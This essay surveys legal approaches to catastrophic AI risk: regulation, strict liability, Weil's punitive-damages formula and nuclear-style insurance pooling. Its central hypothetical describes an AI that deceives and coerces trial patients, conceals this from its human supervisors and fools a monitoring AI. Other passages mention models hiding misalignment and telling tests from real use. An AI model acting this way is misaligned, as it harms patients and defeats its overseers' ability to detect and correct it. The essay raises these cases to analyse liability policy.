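In a May 2024 article, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung gave tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary, role" and wrote that society, if forced to choose, should probably prefer regulation. Four months later, in a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", Ramakrishnan argued that detailed government requirements might be premature because researchers still understood little about AI safety and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged.

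By July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan had proposed rules that would apply to large AI developers regardless of which models they build or how customers use them (*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025). They thought these rules should mainly help policymakers and the public understand the risks, at least for now. The lightest version might require developers to disclose their riskiest activities and any especially dangerous abilities in their models. Under the strictest version, officials would supervise AI development as closely as nuclear safety.

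In his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan concludes that a robust system of advance regulation is "urgently required". He argues that developers must have a legal duty to investigate and reduce the risks they create, and that independent experts or officials must have the power to check that they do it well. Part of his reasoning is that liability can't deter companies from risking harms larger than their worth, and may discourage them from looking for dangers. Van der Merwe and colleagues had already made both points in 2024. The change since then, Ramakrishnan says in a footnote about his opinion piece, is that dangerous capabilities "are now emerging".

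Ramakrishnan cites several pieces of evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic held back a model from public release because it could find and exploit software flaws. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one of them had reached that point. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July 2026. Apart from the break-in, this evidence is largely companies' assessments of their own products, and Ramakrishnan notes that there is no public record of successful AI-assisted bioterrorism. Someone who thinks the companies overstate what their models can do could therefore still hold his 2024 position.

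Ramakrishnan still defends negligence as the right basis for liability, and wants courts to make it easier to sue when a model behaves in an obviously defective way. He also wants liability to remain as a backstop once regulation is in place, because regulators may lack expertise or side with the industry. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, likewise doubt that holding developers liable is the most effective way to make AI safe, drawing on experience with insurance against cyberattacks.

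### What the rules now require

The European Union's AI Act contains the most demanding of these rules. According to *Catastrophic Liability*, officials presume a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under Article 55 of the Act, the company behind such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not define systemic risk by a number of deaths or a sum of money.

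California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks and report critical safety incidents to the state.

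Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, which would have made some AI companies liable for harm. The new law caps financial penalties at $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025), while its threshold for catastrophic property damage is $1 billion.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, also requires safety plans and incident reports. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the text close to California's, which has a lower figure of more than 50 people. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

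These American definitions cover a sudden loss of control or an engineered epidemic, but they leave out much of the harm that could spread through widely used AI. If a thousand hospitals relied on the same model and it miscalculated drug doses, thousands of patients could die without any weapon, crime or escape from control. A gradual loss of human influence over the economy would not be a single incident. The EU's definition can cover more because it includes serious harm to society as a whole.

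Thresholds based on computing power may also become less useful over time. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that they made sense while developers improved models mainly by using more computation in initial training. Regulators could track who was buying the chips and energy, and roughly predict how capable the next model would be. If progress comes from other methods, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would avoid this problem by covering the company, whatever method it used.

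### How rules shape negligence cases

Safety rules can also help people who sue. Suppose a state required an annual brake inspection and the bakery had skipped it. Courts often treat breaking a law as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the law is meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, so the cyclist would not have to persuade a jury that careful firms inspect their brakes. Similarly, the victim of an AI-assisted attack might point to a developer's failure to run a legally required test, although she would still have to prove that the omission led to her injury.

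Voluntary standards can have a similar effect. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US standards agency NIST, may already carry legal weight because American courts judge care partly by such standards. But following common practice does not always protect a defendant. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not having a working radio receiver aboard, although tugboats commonly sailed without one, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer could lose on similar reasoning for omitting a cheap test, even if its rivals omitted it too.

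Obeying a regulation is usually evidence of care, but it does not make a company immune from liability unless a legislature says so. Van der Merwe and colleagues allow that protecting companies that meet the rules might be one way to balance innovation with safety, but they caution that a company protected in this way has less reason to do more than the rules require. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts make mistakes, and that a company that can't predict their decisions may give up a product that would have benefited society. They say a regulator can reduce this danger by setting standards in advance, and that complying should sometimes protect a company from suits altogether.

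Rules that let companies write their own plans may also give them a reason to promise little. A plaintiff can cite a developer's failure to follow its published plan in court, and a vague plan is harder to break. The policy group ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that, in the past two years, all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety promises or found ways around them. It also argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. That describes American law better than European law, since the AI Act requires companies to reduce systemic risks.

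### Could regulators do the job?

In a commentary criticizing advance rules, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that frontier AI carries real risks but says existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate them. Van der Merwe and colleagues have similar doubts about whether judges and juries have the expertise to decide if a developer took reasonable care. An agency can at least hire specialists, demand documents before an accident and build up knowledge from one model to the next.

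Regulators may also come to serve the companies they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. Van der Merwe and colleagues think lobbyists would find it harder to influence many courts in different states than one central agency, and they count this as a reason to keep liability. Rules can become less effective even without bribery or lobbying. *Catastrophic Liability* describes research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that officials and companies followed formal procedures while overlooking safety problems they did not want to face.

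One proposed remedy is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body with legal powers under government supervision. The Cato commentary points to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American securities firms. According to an article in Lawfare, officials in the executive branch are considering such a body for AI. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, and a company could appeal its decisions to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Because the industry would help run the body, there is a risk of capture, which the article proposes to address by carefully designing the body's governance and its relationship with the supervisor.

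American regulators' lack of binding powers is harder to remedy, because only legislatures can grant them. Three states have enacted laws requiring safety plans for frontier AI, according to ARI (2026), and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a proposal for federal legislation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its proposal in June 2026, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI. At about the same time, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, proposed a bipartisan draft bill.

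ARI also reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. This is control before deployment, but developers cannot prepare for unpublished criteria, and an injured person cannot cite them in court as a standard of care.

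## The view that liability can be rebuilt to cover catastrophes

Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law, agrees with van der Merwe and colleagues that American tort law cannot handle catastrophic AI risk in its present form. He thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. They conclude that safety rules should come first, whereas he wants judges and legislatures to change tort law so that it can be the main way of controlling the risk. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that developers of advanced AI pay for the harm it does even if they were careful, and pay punitive damages when an accident shows that a far worse one was possible. They would also have to carry insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as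 a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) announced a February 2026 talk at which he was due to present the same plan.

### A cost that falls on other people

When a bakery skips a brake service on its delivery van, it keeps the savings while cyclists bear the added danger. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and their usual remedy is to make whoever causes it pay. Frontier AI creates the same problem on a larger scale because developers profit from a model while everyone else bears most of the risk, as Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*.

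In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview by Filan, Weil imagined a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected profit is $50 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh safety rules, so the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion, which exceeds the expected profit even without counting future generations. The company would still gain from the gamble because it can lose only what it owns.

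Governments often tax externalities, and Weil used to argue for a tax on carbon emissions, but he thinks liability suits AI better. A carbon tax works because every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage and emissions are easy to measure, while nobody could prove that a particular car caused a particular flood. With AI, he argues, a model's size does not show how dangerous it is, so a tax on size would cost a careful developer as much as a careless one. But a person injured by an AI system can often identify the system, which makes it practical to charge the developer after the harm.

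Liability also lets developers choose their own precautions. Weil values this because even the leading developers do not know how to make very capable models reliably safe. A company that expected to pay for the harm from a dangerous release might decide on its own to wait six months for better safety tools.

### Paying without having been careless

Under negligence law, an injured person has to name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Weil thinks this will often be impossible while nobody knows how to build a safe system. Jurors also seldom ask whether a risky activity was worthwhile at all, as in the example of the truck driver's prettier route. Weil told Filan they would be just as unlikely to ask whether a developer should have built a different kind of AI. Design defect claims face a similar difficulty, because the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative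 design would have prevented the injury.

Strict liability would make these questions irrelevant. Weil would have courts treat the training and deployment of models with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. He considers this a modest step, because courts would only be adding to an existing category, but he doubts they will do so until they take AI risk more seriously. If one company trained a model, another adapted it and a third deployed it, the victim could sue all three. Each company whose own part was abnormally dangerous would be strictly liable, and negligence law would apply to the others.

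He also expects strict liability to encourage safety research. A developer liable only for negligence has a reason to adopt established precautions but little reason to invent new ones. Under strict liability, any discovery that prevented accidents would save the developer money.

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability may suppress benefits that a developer cannot charge for. Suppose a security tool would earn its developer $50 million, save strangers $300 million by helping them repair their software, and cause $100 million in expected harm through criminal misuse. Society would gain $250 million from its release, but a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $50 million and so would hold the tool back. In a negligence case, a court could count the strangers' gains in favour of the release.

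Weil answers that governments should reward such benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of giving developers a hidden subsidy by letting them pass their risks on to others. In this example, a $60 million prize would be enough to bring about the release. But officials would have to recognise the benefit and offer the money in advance, and Weil does not trust them to make similar judgements about risk.

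Ramakrishnan would rather adjust negligence law. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a child's suicide, he would let a jury find the developer careless without further proof. He would also let people sue when a developer's carelessness led its AI sales agent to defraud them. Negligence law gives them no claim today because their loss is purely financial. These changes would help victims recover their losses, but they would not make a developer pay for risking a catastrophe that didn't happen.

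### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

Weil calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too large for any court to enforce compensation. His paper put the threshold for such harm at $1 trillion, but he understands that liability policies now top out at about $10 billion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for any company that could show it had more coverage. The company would pay ordinary compensation for harms below the threshold. It would pay for the risk of larger harms in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases.

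In his main example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. It also fools a weaker but more trusted AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the patients very ill, and 100 of them sue over $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all.

The system was misaligned, meaning it did not do what the people using it wanted. The misbehavior was discovered, perhaps because the system had no aim beyond finishing the trial. A system with larger aims might have concealed its misalignment until it could do far more damage, and Weil doubts that the company could have ruled this out in advance.

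Suppose the jury finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Since nobody could collect that money after the catastrophe, Weil would have the court award it now. Each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, and total damages would be $2.01 billion instead of $10 million. He suggests a law that would send part of the punitive damages to a fund for AI safety, so that victims would not keep the whole windfall.

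The general formula is in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's punitive damages are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm, $2 billion in the example. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm, so CP / CT is $100,000 out of $10 million, or 1%. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophe. If all the injuries are equally related to it, the fraction is 1 and each patient receives $20 million.

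N is the hardest of these to estimate. Weil would have experts list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then test whether it is able to do each one and whether it would. If there were a 5% chance that the system could help to start a pandemic and a 2% chance that it would do so if it could, the combined chance would be 0.1%. With a loss of $1 trillion, that adds $1 billion to N. A separate 0.1% chance of an equally costly attack on power grids would bring N to $2 billion. The result is a lower bound, since the experts may overlook some dangers. It could also be too low because, as Bengio and colleagues reported, models have become better at telling tests from real use.

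### When a near miss is unlikely

In the example, the company pays $2 billion because its system happened to fail in a small way first, but most systems that could cause a catastrophe may never have a near miss. Let r be the chance of the catastrophe, L the loss, and q the chance that the system causes a near miss that ends in a judgment. If the company pays r × L after a near miss and nothing otherwise, it expects to pay only q × r × L. With q at 10%, that is $200 million, so the company has no reason to spend more than that on removing a risk that costs the rest of the world $2 billion. For the company to take the whole risk into account, the charge has to be r × L / q, or $20 billion, which would give each patient $200 million.

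Weil's formula can produce either $2 billion or $20 billion, depending on how one reads CT. He defines CT as the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause. A 10% chance of $10 million in harm is an expected harm of $1 million, so each patient's share is 10% instead of 1%, and the 100 patients together receive $20 billion, the corrected amount. But when he explains how a jury would find CT, he treats it as the harm the system has actually done, reasoning that the company will have withdrawn the system after the accident. That harm is $10 million, so the patients together receive $2 billion, as in his own worked example.

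The smaller charge is nearly right if a near miss is very likely. At q = 90%, the corrected charge is only $2.2 billion. Weil told Filan that his plan needs each system to be very likely to have at least one near miss before any catastrophe. When that condition fails, a jury following his worked example would undercharge, and his definition of CT is the better guide.

The correction follows an older argument by the economists Polinsky and Shavell, which Weil cites. They argue that if only one victim in ten sues, that victim should receive ten times the harm, so that the company still pays in full on average. The correction has a limit, because the charge grows as near misses become rarer. At q = 1% it would be $200 billion, far more than any liability policy now covers, and a company that could not pay it would again be judgment-proof.

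### Which injuries carry the charge

A developer could reduce its bill by preventing small accidents that have little to do with catastrophes. Weil's last fraction, EP / EA, is meant to counter this. EP is an elasticity, a measure of how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this elasticity across all compensable harms.

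Suppose that 50 of the trial's patients fell ill because the system deceived them, and 50 because it misread a dosing table. Preventing such deception would make a catastrophe much less likely, so those patients' injuries have an elasticity of 1. Preventing dosing errors would reduce the risk only slightly, so the other patients' injuries have an elasticity of 0.2. The average is 0.6, so each deceived patient receives $20 million × 1/0.6, or about $33 million, and each of the others receives about $7 million. The total is still $2 billion, but the company now saves far more by preventing deception than dosing errors.

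The fraction divides the damages among plaintiffs without changing the total. If dosing errors were the only compensable harm expected, EP and EA would both be 0.2, and the company would pay the full $2 billion for accidents that revealed almost nothing about the danger. That does not match the aim Weil stated in a reply to a reader, which was to make punitive damages available only to the extent that the best precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large one. A court could achieve this by multiplying by EP alone, which would cut the dosing patients' total to $400 million, or by refusing punitive damages when EP was very low.

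### Insurance as a second opinion

Punitive damages deter only companies that believe they might have to pay them. A developer that considers catastrophe impossible will ignore them, and competition may favour such developers, as van der Merwe and colleagues warned. Weil therefore wants legislatures to require developers to carry enough liability insurance before deploying potentially dangerous models. An insurer loses money if it underestimates the danger, so it has a reason to be more cautious than an optimistic founder. A company that could not find an affordable policy could deploy its model only if it raised enough capital from investors to cover the possible harm itself.

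This would turn a future penalty into an immediate cost. Weil told Filan that it would also fit a licensing system, in which a regulator could estimate the worst harm a model might do and set the required cover, instead of just allowing or forbidding its release. He admits this is a hybrid of liability and advance regulation. It also brings back part of the problem he hoped to avoid, because officials would have to judge a model's capabilities before anyone had seen it fail.

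Insurance cannot replace punitive damages, though. An insurer that has sold a $10 billion policy loses the same amount in a $20 billion disaster as in a $1 trillion disaster, so it has little reason to charge more for the risk of the larger one. Weil rejects the American arrangement for nuclear power, which combines compulsory insurance with a cap on liability, because he wants AI developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

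### What the law would have to allow

Weil considers punitive damages the hardest part of the plan to bring about. Because existing law requires malice or recklessness, a company that had carefully tested the clinical-trial system would normally owe no punitive damages, even if it were strictly liable for the patients' injuries.

The malice requirement makes little sense if punitive damages serve only to deter. Compensation can fall short because the possible harm is uninsurable or because few victims sue, and neither depends on malice. But many judges and scholars also see punitive damages as an expression of society's disapproval, so punishing a careful company seems wrong to them. Courts have not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's argument in the decades since its publication, and Weil expects his own to fare no better. He thinks state courts have the power to drop the requirement, but doing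 so only for AI would be odd.

Plaintiffs might meet the present standard for punitive damages in some cases. Under Ramakrishnan's reading, an internal memo that put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.2% could be strong evidence of recklessness. Weil's formula would also cover a developer that had no such memo but should have known about the danger, which is where existing law is least likely to allow punitive damages.

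The US Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages are a further obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few awards with more than a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy constitutional due process. The ratio in the clinical trial is 200 to 1, or 2,000 to 1 after the correction for rare near misses. At 9 to 1, the patients could receive $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5% of the $2 billion.

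In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because of the harm the defendant's scheme could have done if it had succeeded. This decision is the closest support for making a company pay after a near miss, although TXO had acted in bad faith. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all the victims of a hypothetical catastrophe would be outside it.

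A statute might ease part of the constitutional difficulty. According to Weil, the court worries about companies that had no fair warning of a large penalty, and a law passed in advance would warn them. But such a law might not overcome the objections to the ratio and to punishment for harm to strangers.

Under American law, when someone dies, relatives can sue for lost financial support, and the estate can sue for medical bills and suffering before the death. In almost every state, nobody can recover damages for the value of the life to the person who died. If everyone died at once without pain, there would be no medical bills, suffering or surviving relatives, so damages would be zero. Weil doubts that courts would take this literally, but he wants state legislatures to change the rule because it undervalues deaths in general.

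Even under strict liability, courts would still have to decide proximate cause. A developer can foresee that a misaligned system might hurt people, but hardly that it will pressure patients into a drug trial. Weil's proposal therefore depends on courts accepting, as they often do in other cases, that the general kind of harm must be foreseeable but the details need not be.

He prefers legislation for most of these changes because only a legislature can require insurance or announce the rules before the first accident. Legislation would also answer van der Merwe and colleagues' complaint that courts make law too slowly, because companies would respond to the expected charge without waiting for a judgment.

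### Can a jury put a price on a catastrophe?

Experts disagree widely about the risk from AI, so punitive damages based on their estimates would vary just as much. If the chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe were 0.002% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $20 million. Each side could probably find a qualified expert to support its figure.

Weil replies that juries already decide technical questions by listening to opposing experts, and that their awards need to be right only on average. If the correct award were $2 billion, but half of all juries awarded nothing and half awarded $4 billion, a company would still expect to pay $2 billion on average. This works only if companies can pay the high awards. A company with $3 billion in assets would pay either nothing or $3 billion, an average of $1.5 billion, so unpredictable juries would weaken deterrence even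 if they were unbiased.

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a simpler method, intended to limit the discretion of judges and juries. A fixed rule would increase punitive damages for each warning sign present from a list, such as an AI system improving itself. Weil told Filan that the weights given to the signs seem arbitrary and that many of the signs are a matter of degree, so jurors would still have to use their judgement.

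Weil also argues that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury can make a better estimate than a regulator because it knows how the system failed. His own formula reduces this advantage, because N is the risk that a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated when the developer trained or released the system. The accident can show experts which dangers to examine, and perhaps what the developer should have noticed, but Weil says they should not raise the probability merely because the accident happened.

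Some safety rules also require less knowledge than a damages award. For example, a $1 million test that would halve the risk is worth requiring whether the expected harm is $20 million or $2 billion, so a regulator does not need to know which figure is right. A jury would need to know in order to set damages. Weil's argument is stronger when nobody can name a useful precaution, because a regulator would then have nothing to require.

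### Companies that remove the warning signs

A developer can avoid punitive damages by preventing near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely. For example, it might train a model to behave well in routine work, where people would notice deception, and do nothing about how the model would behave if it had the chance to seize a power grid. Weil accepts that this could happen, and in the reply quoted above he gave it as the reason to put so much weight on elasticity.

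Weighting helps while some near misses remain, because it makes preventing the revealing ones more valuable, but how the court sets the total also matters. If a company always pays $2 billion after a near miss, cutting the chance of one from 10% to 1% lowers its expected bill from $200 million to $20 million, while the expected harm from the catastrophe stays at $2 billion. The company could profitably spend up to $180 million on hiding the problem. With the r × L / q correction, the charge would rise from $20 billion to $200 billion, and the expected bill would stay at $2 billion. The correction therefore makes the company pay enough and stops it from gaining by suppressing near misses, provided that it can pay and that the jury can estimate q.

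Neither method works if the company eliminates near misses, because then no plaintiff can sue. Insurance would not help much either, because an insurer confident that it would never face a punitive award would have no reason to charge for one. Weil concedes this and says that other policies would be needed if near misses were unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to expect that.

Companies might also avoid learning about the danger, as Ramakrishnan warns, and larger awards would make this worse, because a company's own safety team might produce the 0.2% estimate that could cost it $2 billion. Counting what the company should have known reduces the reward for ignorance, but a jury cannot easily work out what a test would have shown if nobody ran it.

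Weil acknowledges that even a perfect version of his plan would not cover some dangers. In his example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI then rushes out a system that causes harm. No court would make Meta pay for that harm, so he thinks direct regulation of such releases may be justified. He also thinks a government that took over AI development would be hard to deter, because it can block lawsuits against itself and does not respond to costs as a company does.

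### How far lawmakers have gone

Some American states have made it easier to sue over AI, mostly to address ordinary accidents. Ramakrishnan cites a California law that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own, and another that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. A Michigan bill would allow punitive damages for children harmed by such chatbots.

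The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), which senators introduced in 2025, would give people a federal right to sue AI developers, based on product liability. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a discussion draft of a broader bill, the Trump America AI Act. Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, reports that developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and broken warranties over physical, financial and psychological harm. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", plaintiffs would not have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, which would remove one of the obstacles Weil sees in product liability. Blackburn had not formally introduced the bill when Stone wrote that month.

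At a September 30 hearing on attacks by AI agents, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models, according to Grande (2026), in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued that AI agents are products and that companies should pay for what they break. Many other Republicans have instead stressed competition with China, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. By October 1, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.

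Their AI Agent Accountability Act would extend parts of the main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would cover people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and they failed to add reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop offenders.

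This differs greatly from Weil's plan. A developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable, so the standard is closer to negligence than to strict liability. The clinical-trial patients would get nothing, because no hacking was involved. However, the threat of prison could deter an executive whose company was too poor to pay damages, whereas Weil's punitive damages cannot.

On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Weil worries most about third parties because they never agreed to take the risk and the price of the product does not reflect it. The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for "catastrophic" AI risks (Grande 2026, *House, Senate Dems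 Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

Weil told Filan in 2024 that when American legislatures change tort law, they almost always make it harder to sue. He hoped AI might be an exception, because making companies pay for harm would look moderate compared with a ban or a pause. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. By mid-October 2026, Congress had passed no federal AI law and was out of session until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

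## The view that catastrophic losses must be pooled

Weil wants each developer to bear the risk of its own worst accident. Because no single company could pay for one, other scholars propose spreading the loss over all frontier developers, the insurance industry and finally the state. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that the most cover any one company can buy, usually by combining several policies, is under $20 billion. American property and liability insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion of capital for unexpected claims. A single $1 trillion catastrophe would use up nearly all of it, including the capital that backs insurance on the country's houses, cars and factories.

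Cristian Trout, who has written several of these proposals, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business that could gain if the law required such insurance. He says the company did not pay for this study, and he held similar views as an independent researcher in 2024.

### Three layers of money for a nuclear accident

Most of these proposals are modeled on American nuclear power, which *Catastrophic Liability* calls the most direct parallel to frontier AI. In the 1950s, electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors without insurance, and insurers were unwilling to sell it. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry must pay after an accident and ensures that money is available up to that limit.

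The act also makes a reactor's owner assume all liability for nuclear damage to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), so victims do not have to work out whether a supplier's faulty valve was to blame. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defenses. Every other property and liability policy in the country excludes nuclear accidents because this system covers them.

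Private insurance pays first. Each nuclear plant site must carry $500 million of it, the most that insurers sell. The average site pays a premium of about $1.5 million a year, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors.

If the damage exceeds the first layer of $500 million, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. A 5% surcharge can bring the total from both layers to about $16.3 billion. Owners pay nothing towards the second layer until an accident happens, and then at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year.

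Suppose an accident did $10 billion of harm. Insurers would pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners across the country would owe $100 million for each reactor, spread over a little more than four years. The company that caused the accident would owe the same amount per reactor as the others, although it would also have lost its plant.

If the accident caused $50 billion of harm, the victims would still be almost $34 billion short. Congress would then have to decide whether to provide more, and the act does not specify a source for the money.

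No accident has required money from the second layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They immediately gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not need, and some families did. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Supporters of the act say that ordinary lawsuits might not have paid victims as quickly or as reliably. Critics say that the limit subsidizes nuclear power because plant owners never have to insure against the full cost of the worst accident.

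### Fukushima and unlimited liability

Japanese law set no limit on a nuclear plant operator's liability. When three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant released radiation after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), owed compensation for all of the damage. TEPCO could not pay this alone, and the Japanese government had to provide funds. Damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites.

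The same agency calculates that a similar accident involving three reactors at one American site would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, because the second layer would be due once for each reactor. Congress would decide what to do about losses above the limit, and the government could be asked to pay for them. The Japanese government paid even though TEPCO's liability was unlimited. One accident is not enough to tell whether unlimited liability had made TEPCO more careful than a limit would have.

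### What insurers do about AI now

AI developers have no comparable system. Much of the insurance that now covers AI accidents does so unintentionally, through general policies that never mention AI. Insurers call this silent coverage. If a model's dosing error injures a patient and the hospital's liability policy does not mention AI, the insurer may well have to pay, because courts tend to read an ambiguous contract in the customer's favor.

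Insurers have begun to withdraw this cover. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard contract terms for American insurers, filed forms that have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies since January 2026. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that insurers including WR Berkley and Cincinnati Financial have filed their own exclusions, and that American regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. Its 37 listed authors include Weil and employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, though the report says that not all of them endorse every claim.

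A few insurers now sell policies specifically for AI failures, such as false answers and leaked data, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues think the largest corporate users will need ten to a hundred times as much. The group, which mostly wants the market to grow, believes insurers could offer billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if they share accident data and agree on safety standards.

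A fault that many customers share will be the hardest to insure against. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts a classic list of conditions for insurance, which include a limit on the largest possible loss and a premium that both sides can accept. If each of the thousand hospitals in the example used a different model, an insurer could expect about ten claims a year and set its premiums accordingly. If they all used the same model, the insurer might collect premiums for decades and then receive a thousand claims in a week.

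Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply over 80% of the models that businesses access online. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses that begin with a failure of the underlying model. A hospital could then insure against its own mistakes in setting up the software, but not against a fault in a model it shares with other hospitals. According to Trout, existing policies also almost always exclude failures of critical infrastructure, such as a blackout or the collapse of a payment network.

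Insurers can add to the damage of a catastrophe by suddenly withdrawing coverage. Before September 11, 2001, they included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. Because many bank loans required such insurance, major construction projects stopped and airlines could not fly until the federal government agreed to share future losses. Trout and colleagues fear a similar withdrawal after an AI catastrophe, and want the state and the industry to decide beforehand who will pay.

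### An insurer that the developers own

Trout doubts that developers will buy catastrophe insurance unless the law makes them, because founders who underestimate a danger see little reason to insure against it. Insurers also dislike new risks with no record of losses. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, priced at 6% to 10% of the policy's limit. A typical cyberattack policy costs 0.05% to 0.5% of its limit. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million.

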